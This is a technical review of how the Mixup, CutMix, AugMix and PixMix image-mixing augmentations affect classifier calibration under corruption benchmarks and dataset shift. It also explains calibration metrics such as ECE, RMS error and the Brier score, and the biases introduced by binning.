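# Calibration of Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix image classifiers under corruption and dataset shift

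## Confidence, calibration and dataset shift

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar", and attaches a probability to its answer. It is calibrated when those probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration matters when decisions depend on the probability as well as the answer. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure.

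Researchers have mostly checked calibration on test images from the same source as the training images. Deployed classifiers must also handle fog, blur, poor light and unfamiliar kinds of images, which tend to make their probabilities less reliable. Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix train a classifier on blended images, which can change its probabilities as well as its accuracy.

### Confidence and calibration

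The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative or large, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For K classes with logits z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax turns a network's logits into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the logits 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Softmax turns these into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is about 0.84.

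The formula does not guarantee that predictions with confidence 0.84 are correct 84% of the time. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days. If it rains on about seventy of them, the forecaster is calibrated. If it rains on only fifty, the forecaster is overconfident, and if it rains on ninety, underconfident. Guo and colleagues similarly define a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. The signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction of an error. It is +0.20 for the overconfident forecaster and −0.20 for the underconfident one.

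Calibration is a separate property from accuracy. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. A network can also become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, an old five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet, from the family of networks used for most results on this topic. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the ResNet was more accurate but overconfident. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions, was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet.

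Guo and colleagues start their explanation from the penalty that training minimises, which shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class grows. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by raising its confidence, but its accuracy on new images does not rise to match. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay (a pressure towards small weights), though they did not claim to have shown causes.

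The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed. It divides all the logits by one positive number T before softmax, giving probabilities softmax(z/T). A T above 1 lowers every confidence and a T below 1 raises it. In the example above, T = 2 lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.84 to 0.63, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.98. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class and accuracy do not change. After training, the user fits T on held-out labelled images by choosing the value that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution.

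### The test sets

Dataset shift is a difference between the training images and the test images, with the classes unchanged. Most of the evidence on shift for classifiers trained on CIFAR or ImageNet comes from eight public test sets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers use its 50,000 validation images as the ordinary test set.

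| Test set | Images | Classes | Change from the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10,000, each in 75 corrupted versions | 10 | noise, blur, weather effects, digital damage |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10,000, each in 75 corrupted versions | 100 | the same corruptions |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 corrupted versions | 1,000 | the same corruptions |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 50,000, each in 50 corrupted versions | 1,000 | corruptions chosen to look unlike those of ImageNet-C |
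| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, gathered by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, cartoons, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

**Corruptions.** Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the sets whose names end in "-C". They stand for damage to an image whose content stays the same. A program applies 15 corruptions to the ordinary test images, each at five severities:

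- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, as from low light or bit errors
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

*AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AugMix, reports that the error of modern classifiers rises from 22% on ordinary ImageNet images to 64% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C.

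Two conventions can mislead a reader who compares papers. First, Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra corruption for each of the four groups, and some researchers include these. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), for example, counts 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Second, many papers divide a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. The 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich report for a ResNet-50 is an average of these ratios, in percent, not the percentage of images the network got wrong.

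The benchmark is meant to test a classifier on corruptions it has never seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them. Leaving them out by name may not be enough. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on images overlaid with altered copies of themselves and tested them on motion blur. The networks whose copies were shifted or otherwise moved did much better than the baseline. No training image had motion blur, but an image overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks rather like a blurred one.

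ImageNet-C-bar tests whether an augmentation's gains extend beyond the standard ImageNet-C corruptions. It contains 10 corruptions, selected from 30 new ones because they lay furthest from ImageNet-C in a network's internal features. Their severities were set so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same error on both sets, and its error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar. With AugMix, the error was 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on ImageNet-C-bar, so the gain was about two fifths smaller on the new set. These results don't measure calibration, but they are a reason to distrust any result for an augmentation that rests on the standard corruptions alone.

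ImageNet-V2 represents the mildest shift because its new photographs were collected by the same rules as ImageNet's. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) returned to the photo site Flickr, kept to a similar period of uploads and repeated the original selection by paid annotators. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of networks. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images, since keeping only the easiest candidates almost restored the old accuracies. The size of the real drop is disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that corrects for biases in the selection and estimates a drop of 3.6 points.

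A change of style, such as from photograph to sketch, removes the colours and textures that a classifier has learned but keeps the shape. To build ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name and removed irrelevant results by hand. Where fewer than 50 pictures remained for a class, they made up the difference with flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet classified 12% of the sketches correctly.

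ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, covers many more styles. ImageNet's annotators were instructed to accept only photographs, so the training set leaves out renditions like these. A ResNet-50 had an error of 7.9% on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two sets are not fully independent.

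ImageNet-A contains photographs selected to be difficult for a particular network, ResNet-50. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded photographs of 200 classes and kept only those that the network misclassified and to whose true class it gave at most 15% probability. This filter reduced 81,413 pictures of dragonflies to 8,925, and after a further round to vary the kinds of mistake, people picked 80. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2% of the finished set correctly, while people managed about 90%. When accuracy is close to zero, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy nearly equals mean confidence, so a network gets a low score there mostly by being unsure.

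An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs. On the two sets with 200 classes, testers can apply softmax to all 1,000 outputs or only to the 200 relevant ones. Dropping the other 800 terms from the softmax sum raises the probabilities of the remaining classes, so calibration scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

### What happens to calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of calibration under dataset shift. For images, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, with only random flips and crops as augmentation, and tested both on 16 corruption types at five severities. Besides the plain network, they tested temperature scaling, with T fitted on clean images; ensembles, which average the probabilities of ten separately trained networks; and several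 methods that add randomness to the network's weights or units.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity rose, whatever the method. The table gives the spread of ECE over the corrupted versions.

| Training data | Method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10 | temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
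| CIFAR-10 | ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet | temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet | ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the plain network's confidence was off by 29 percentage points or more on average. ECE is unsigned, so these figures do not show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident. The AugMix paper describes networks as usually overconfident on clean images and much more so under shift.

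Ovadia and colleagues also found that better calibration on clean images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. For example, temperature scaling had low ECE on clean and mildly corrupted images and stayed ahead of the plain network under stronger corruption, but its ECE climbed steeply with severity. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the median ECE by about three fifths and the upper quartile by less than two fifths. ECE climbs because T is fitted to correct the gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images and stays fixed when the images change. If T brings both to 90%, and heavy fog then cuts accuracy to 60% but confidence only to 80%, the classifier is again overconfident, by 20 points.

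The ranking of methods on clean images can even reverse under shift. Ovadia and colleagues rotated or shifted images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by growing amounts. A network that learned a distribution over each of its weights had the lowest accuracy on the original test images, but on strongly altered images it had the best Brier score, which combines accuracy and calibration.

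These results are from 2019 and concern artificial corruptions. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies still rely on such corruptions alone. It tested 420 networks, trained on eight tasks including wildlife photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, on real changes of place, population and equipment. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on images from the original source, so a method can look good or bad depending on which of the two a study reports. Networks fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of data) were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles helped in both settings.

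Neither study compared training on mixed images with ordinary training. They therefore do not show whether any calibration gain from Mixup, CutMix, AugMix or PixMix on clean images lasts as the shift grows, or how that gain compares in size with what a different architecture, pretraining or an ensemble could provide.

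## How Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix change the training data

All four methods build new training images from existing pictures and leave the test images unchanged. They make a new mixture each time a training image is used, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. The methods differ in what they mix and how they label the result.

### Mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed blending two training images pixel by pixel and blending their labels in the same proportions. A label here is a list with one number per class, normally 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others (a hard label). From images x_i and x_j with labels y_i and y_j, Mixup makes the training example

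x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.

If x_i shows a cat, x_j shows a dog and λ is 0.7, the mixed image looks like a double exposure with the cat more visible. Its label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog".

Mixup draws λ from Beta(α, α), a symmetric distribution between 0 and 1 with density λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1)/B(α,α), where the beta function B(α,α) makes the total probability 1. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. When α is below 1, draws cluster near 0 and 1, so one image usually dominates, and as α approaches 0 Mixup becomes ordinary training. When α is above 1, draws cluster around one half.

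Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR, where Mixup cut the test error of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2%. On ImageNet they used 0.2 or 0.4, because values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy and large values made the network underfit the training images.

### CutMix

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, considered Mixup's overlays unnatural and locally ambiguous. They pasted a rectangle from one image over the same region of another:

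1. Draw λ from Beta(α, α). Yun and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments.
2. Pick a random point in the image as the centre of a rectangle with sides W√(1−λ) and H√(1−λ), where W and H are the image's width and height. The rectangle's area is then a share 1 − λ of the image.
3. Trim any part of the rectangle that sticks out beyond the border.
4. Copy the pixels inside the rectangle from the second image into the first.
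5. Reset λ to the share of the first image that is still visible, and blend the labels as in Mixup.

If CutMix draws a λ of 0.75 for images 224 pixels square, the pasted rectangle measures 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. If the rectangle's centre lands in a corner, only 56 by 56 pixels remain after trimming at the image's edges, and the first image's label share rises from 0.75 to about 0.94.

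At α = 1, trimming the patch reduces its average share of the image from half to about 32%. Large patches lose the most area, so many mixtures end up closer to an even split, and the larger of the two label shares averages about 0.72 instead of 0.75.

CutMix weights the labels by area alone, so a patch that contains only the lawn behind a dog still adds its full share of "dog" to the label. Some later mixing methods try to correct this weakness. CutMix nevertheless lowered the ImageNet error of a ResNet-50 from 23.7% to 21.4%, compared with 22.6% for Mixup in the same experiment.

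### AugMix

AugMix mixes an image only with altered copies of itself. The alterations are simple operations such as rotating the image, shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels, each at a random strength. In the default version, Hendrycks and colleagues build a mixture as follows:

1. Make three chains of operations. For each chain, draw three operations at random, then apply just the first, the first two or all three to the original image, with equal chances.
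2. Draw three weights w_1, w_2 and w_3 that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two shares. Add the three altered images together with these weights to get x_aug.
3. Draw m from Beta(α, α) and blend the result with the original: x_augmix = m·x_orig + (1 − m)·x_aug.

Long chains of operations can distort an image until it no longer looks like its class. AugMix averages the outputs of several chains and mixes in the original image, which gives varied training images with less of this distortion.

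AugMix also changes the penalty that training minimises. For each original image the program makes two separate mixtures and runs all three images through the network, which gives three sets of class probabilities: p_orig, p_1 and p_2. The new penalty is

L(p_orig, y) + c·JS(p_orig; p_1; p_2),

where L is the ordinary classification penalty, y is the original label and c is a fixed weight. The second term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree. To compute it, take their average M = (p_orig + p_1 + p_2)/3, and then

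JS = [KL(p_orig‖M) + KL(p_1‖M) + KL(p_2‖M)]/3,

where KL(p‖M) is the sum of p_k·log(p_k/M_k) over the classes k. If all three agree, JS is zero. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both mixtures, with the rest going to "dog". The average is 0.7 and 0.3, and JS is about 0.054.

This second term does not use the label. Training can reduce the disagreement by making the network more confident on the mixtures or less confident on the original, and in the latter case the term counteracts overconfidence.

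Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts separately by training a Wide ResNet and measuring its error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| Standard cropping and flipping | 26.9% |
| One random chain, no mixing | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with the Jensen-Shannon term | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, without the Jensen-Shannon term | 13.1% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% |

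Most of the gain came from the variety of operations, though mixing and the Jensen-Shannon term each added to it. Applying AugMix on top of Mixup raised the error to 13.3%.

### PixMix

In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) mixed training images with pictures that belong to no class. They collected 14,230 fractals from the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made to activate particular units in a network as strongly as possible. Both have intricate structure, unlike random noise.

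PixMix starts with either the training image or an altered copy of it, with equal probability. It then runs a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to k (4 by default). In each round, it mixes the current image with either a new altered copy of the training image or one of the fractals and feature visualizations.

Each PixMix mixing round either adds two images or multiplies them. Adding gives a·x_1 + b·x_2, and multiplying resembles x_1^a·x_2^b, with a and b drawn separately from a beta distribution. Because a and b need not add up to 1, mixing can brighten or darken the image. At the default setting, one image in five goes through no mixing rounds, and half of those start unaltered, so about a tenth of the training images are unchanged.

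The network must still give the original class. A bird overlaid with a fractal keeps the full label "bird".

The added pictures affect calibration as well as accuracy. The PixMix paper reports RMS calibration error, the square root of the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy over bins. On CIFAR-100-C, this error was 15.5% when PixMix mixed images only with altered copies of themselves, 6.0% when it mixed in only fractals and feature visualizations, and 8.1% when it used both. Using both gave the lowest classification error.

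### Blended labels and original labels

| Method | What it mixes into an image | Label | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | a whole second training image | blended by pixel weight | none |
| CutMix | a patch of a second training image | blended by area | none |
| AugMix | altered copies of the same image | original | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
| PixMix | altered copies, fractals and feature visualizations | original | none |

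Mixup and CutMix blend the labels of the images they combine, while AugMix and PixMix keep the original label. This directly affects confidence, because training on a blended label penalises a network for being nearly certain of one class, even when it has recognised both images perfectly, whereas training on the original label rewards certainty whenever the answer is right.

Label-preserving methods can still reduce overconfidence by making the training images harder. If the network misclassifies some distorted images, high confidence in those predictions increases the loss, so the network has to keep its confidence closer to its accuracy on the training images. This is not guaranteed to hold for images with other kinds of damage.

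The PixMix paper tests AugMix without its Jensen-Shannon term, which needs at least three times the memory per batch. Its AugMix results therefore come from training on the mixed images alone, which matters when comparing them with results from other papers.

### How soft the Mixup labels are

Labels that divide the probability among several classes are called soft. For two images of different classes, a simple measure of softness is the larger of the two label shares. Its mean is

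1/2 + 1/(α·4^α·B(α,α)).

This follows from writing the larger share as 1/2 + |λ − 1/2|. By symmetry, the mean of |λ − 1/2| is the integral of (2λ − 1)[λ(1−λ)]^(α−1) from 1/2 to 1, divided by B(α,α). The integrand is the derivative of −[λ(1−λ)]^α/α, so the integral equals (1/4)^α/α.

| α | Mean larger share | Mixtures whose larger share exceeds 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 42% |
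| 0.3 | 0.87 | 28% |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 19% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2% |

At α = 0.1, nearly two thirds of the mixtures are nearly unmixed images with nearly hard labels, and a minority are strongly blended. At α = 1, almost every mixture has a noticeably soft label. Two papers that report results for "Mixup" may therefore have used very different training labels. Pairs from the same class keep a hard label whatever the mixing weight λ is, but they are only about a tenth of random pairs on CIFAR-10 and a thousandth on ImageNet.

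### Why soft labels lower confidence on ordinary images

The soft label describes the blended image. As a blend approaches one of its two originals, its label approaches that original's hard label, so a flexible enough network could fit the soft labels and still be certain about every unmixed training image. A mean share of 0.75 therefore does not imply that the network should be 75% confident on an ordinary photograph.

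*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives the classifier that minimizes Mixup's loss, given a sufficiently flexible family of functions. Under mild conditions, this classifier also fits the original labels, but the paper constructs a dataset where it does not. Conflicts can arise when a blend of two images matches a real image of another class, because the same input then has two labels.

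Real networks are less flexible, and training on blends also changes their outputs on nearby ordinary images. For a blend labelled 0.75 "cat" and 0.25 "dog", the penalty is −0.75·log p_cat − 0.25·log p_dog, which is lowest when p_cat is 0.75. The "cat" logit then exceeds the "dog" logit by log 3, or about 1.1. If the difference grows to 5, the penalty rises from 0.56 to 1.26. With a hard "cat" label, the same change would cut the penalty from 0.29 to 0.007. The penalty for a hard label always falls as the logit difference grows, but for a soft label it rises once the difference passes a certain point. A network whose outputs change gradually between images cannot have moderate logits on the blends and extreme ones on ordinary images very close to them.

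Zhang and colleagues observed this smoothing on CIFAR-10. Compared with the ordinary network, the Mixup network had outputs that changed less steeply between pairs of training images, and it less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a small example. The data have only two input values, −1 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" a quarter of the time at −1 and three quarters of the time at 1. A logistic model, which turns a straight line into a probability, can match both frequencies exactly with a slope of log 3. At that solution, the Mixup loss with α = 1 has a positive gradient with respect to the slope, so training lowers the slope. If both inputs are equally common, the predicted probability of "yes" at 1 falls from 75% to about 74.8%. Mixup therefore makes a perfectly calibrated model slightly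 underconfident. The effect is tiny here because the model's predictions change gradually between the two inputs. An ordinary deep network's predictions change far more abruptly between classes, so Mixup can flatten them more.

Carratino and Cissé (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, describe Mixup as ordinary training on transformed data with random perturbations added. The transformation comes from averaging over all the images a given image could be blended with. At α = 1, the image with the larger share of a blend makes up 75% of it on average, and the other 25% averages out to the mean of all training images. For a CIFAR-10 cat, the average label is 0.775 for "cat" and 0.025 for each other class. Label smoothing also moves a fixed part of every label to the other classes, but Mixup fades the image toward the mean as well. At test time the network gets the unfaded image. Carratino and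 Cissé found that transforming the test images too, a one-line change, improved both accuracy and calibration.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that Mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity. This is consistent with large networks being the most overconfident. But soft labels lower confidence whether or not the network is overconfident. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) points out that they make predictions on the training data less confident even when those predictions are correct. Labels that are too soft can therefore make an overconfident network underconfident.

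Mixup's effect on confidence is less predictable for images unlike the training images. Yun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and used low confidence to pick out images that contained none of the 100 classes. They scored this with the AUROC, for which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The baseline scored 87.3%, CutMix 94.4% and Mixup 49.3%. They concluded that Mixup had made the network more overconfident on unfamiliar images, but lower confidence on images of the 100 classes would also reduce the score. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result in *On Mixup Training*. With a different network, different data and α = 0.4, Mixup raised the AUROC from 80.6% to 83.3%.

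### Mixing images without mixing labels

Mixup both blends images and softens their labels, and either could change calibration. To separate the two effects, Thulasidasan and colleagues blended pairs of images exactly as in Mixup but gave each blend the hard label of the image with the larger share, so a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog was labeled "cat". They compared this version with full Mixup on several image datasets and network architectures.

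Mixing only the images did not give the calibration benefit of full Mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence. They published this comparison as a bar chart without the underlying values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Two earlier experiments measured how the same change of labels affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 5.5% with ordinary training, 5.2% with blended images and hard labels, and 4.2% with full Mixup. On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues measured an error of 16.5% for the baseline, 15.9% for CutMix with the hard label of the larger part, and 14.5% for full CutMix. Compared with the full methods, hard labels lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 1.4 percentage points. If confidence stayed the same, this drop would widen an overconfident network's signed gap between confidence and accuracy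 by the same amount.

In a blend of 51% cat and 49% dog, the hard label "cat" is nearly arbitrary. AugMix and PixMix never add an object from a competing class, so the original label remains reasonable. The experiment therefore does not show that label-preserving methods in general fail to improve calibration.

Thulasidasan and colleagues also varied the softness of the labels. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet on clean test images, with α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 as the smaller setting:

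| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, smaller α | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

The two Mixup settings have almost the same accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the ECE at α = 1 is five times as high. Thulasidasan and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to underconfidence. Across their experiments, α between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the lowest ECE, while overconfidence kept falling as α rose. A user who chooses α by accuracy could easily get a poorly calibrated network.

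The smaller settings lowered ECE by only 0.004 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on CIFAR-100 in this table. However, the Mixup networks' ECE remained low and showed no upward trend even after 1,000 epochs. Their training loss was still substantial at that point, whereas the baseline had fitted its training images almost perfectly.

### Overlap between training operations and test corruptions

ImageNet-C is a fair test only if the network was not trained on the benchmark's corruptions. Otherwise, the network may have fitted both its predictions and its confidence to them, and a low calibration error would be weak evidence of good calibration under other corruptions.

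AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for good combinations of image operations. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes, along with Cutout, which blanks out part of an image. They also used no noise or blur. When they compared the two methods, they also removed the operations that overlapped with the test corruptions from AutoAugment, so that neither method trained on those corruptions.

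The PixMix paper shows that results can be misleading when training augmentations overlap with test corruptions. It lists separately the methods that train on noise, because noise nearly matches some of the test corruptions. One such method, ANT, trains on noise adapted to be as harmful as possible to the network. On ImageNet-C, ANT reduced a ResNet-50's average error relative to AlexNet from 78.2% to 67.0%. On ImageNet-C-bar, which uses different corruptions, its error was 61.0%, the same as the baseline's.

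Removing augmentations that share a name with a test corruption can leave others that resemble it, as Mintun and colleagues showed in their motion-blur experiment. They also used a network's internal features to measure the distance between a training augmentation and a test corruption. The network tended to do better on a corruption when the augmentation was closer to it.

Mixup and PixMix may also help because their training images resemble some corrupted images. Blending in a second image lowers the contrast of the first and covers it with unrelated texture. In the PixMix paper's ImageNet-C results, Mixup reduced error relative to AlexNet most on low contrast, from 75% to 64%, and frost, from 78% to 68%. It did not reduce error on frosted-glass blur.

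ImageNet-C-bar also favors PixMix, because several of its corruptions overlay an image with artificial patterns, much as PixMix does with fractals. PixMix cut the error from 86% to 48% on concentric waves and from 77% to 48% on plasma-like noise, but only from 48% to 44% on refraction, which bends the image instead of covering it. Testers can report calibration separately for each corruption, since an average hides whether the gain comes from a few that resemble the training images.

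## Measuring calibration error so that results can be compared

Two researchers can test the same classifier on the same images and report different calibration errors. Papers on mixed-image training use several scores, and each depends on settings that the papers do not always report. For example, Thulasidasan and colleagues report ECE, while the AugMix and PixMix papers report RMS calibration error, which is usually higher on the same predictions.

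### The formulas

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy, but a single prediction is only right or wrong. Testers therefore group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare averages. Suppose bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, with mean confidence conf_b and a share acc_b of correct answers. Then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n)·|conf_b − acc_b|

RMS calibration error = √[Σ_b (n_b/n)·(conf_b − acc_b)²]

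signed gap = Σ_b (n_b/n)·(conf_b − acc_b).

ECE and RMS error depend on the choice of bins, unlike the signed gap, which always sums to mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition of ECE left the binning open. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width from 0 to 1. AdaECE uses the same formula as ECE, but its bins hold equal numbers of predictions. For the RMS error in the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the predictions by confidence and put 100 in each bin.

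Equal-width and equal-count bins can give quite different ECE values on clean images. A network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly typically has a confidence above 0.93 on most images. With 15 equal-width bins, most predictions fall into the top bin, so ECE depends mainly on the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. Equal-count bins divide those predictions more finely.

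The Brier score needs no bins. It compares all K class probabilities with the label:

Brier score = (1/n)·Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)².

Here p_ik is the predicted probability of class k for image i, and y_ik is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, for a network that is always certain and right, to 2, for one that is always certain and wrong. Some authors also divide by the number of classes, K, which makes their scores ten times smaller on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times smaller on ImageNet.

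### A worked example

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions at three levels of confidence:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

With one bin per level, the scores are:

- ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.085, or 8.5%
- RMS error = √(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.01) = √0.00775, or 8.8%
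- signed gap = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = +0.045, or +4.5 points

The overconfident predictions contribute 6.5 points and the underconfident ones 2 points. ECE is their sum, 8.5%, and the signed gap is their difference, 4.5 points. A network that was underconfident by 8.5 points throughout would have the same ECE but need the opposite correction. The direction of the error matters particularly for Mixup, because soft labels can turn an overconfident network into an underconfident one. A signed gap near zero does not prove that a network is calibrated, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

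On the same bins, RMS error is never below ECE, because RMS² − ECE² is the variance of the absolute gaps across predictions, which cannot be negative. The two are equal only when every bin has a gap of the same size. They differ most when a few predictions fall in bins with large gaps. For example, if 1% of predictions have a gap of 50 points and the rest have none, ECE is 0.5% and RMS error is 5%.

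The choice between ECE and RMS error can therefore change which network looks better calibrated. Suppose network A's confidence is off by 6 percentage points on every prediction, while network B's is off by 2 points on 90% of its predictions and by 30 points on the other 10%. B has the lower ECE (4.8% against 6%), but A has the lower RMS error (6% against 9.7%). Comparing an ECE from one paper with an RMS error from another is thus of little use for judging which method is better calibrated.

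### How bins distort the score

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes two opposing biases in measured calibration error. One comes from wide bins, which make the error look too small because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. For example, if half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.82 and accuracy 0.77, and the other half have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.93, the bin shows no error although both halves are off by 5 points. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found higher calibration error for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models when it used more bins, and concludes that recalibration methods such as temperature scaling work less well than earlier papers reported.

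Small bins make the error look too large. If a bin holds 100 predictions that are each correct with probability 0.9, the share of correct predictions varies around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. Both ECE and RMS error count this chance difference as miscalibration.

A perfectly calibrated network therefore has an RMS error of about

√(mean of p(1 − p)/m),

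where p is the confidence of each prediction and m is the number of predictions per bin. This is the noise floor. The table gives it for networks whose predictions all have the same confidence.

| Test images | Bins | Predictions per bin | Floor at p = 0.9 | Floor at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 15 | 2,667 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 667 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 40,000 | 100 | 400 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
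| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 10.6% | 17.7% |

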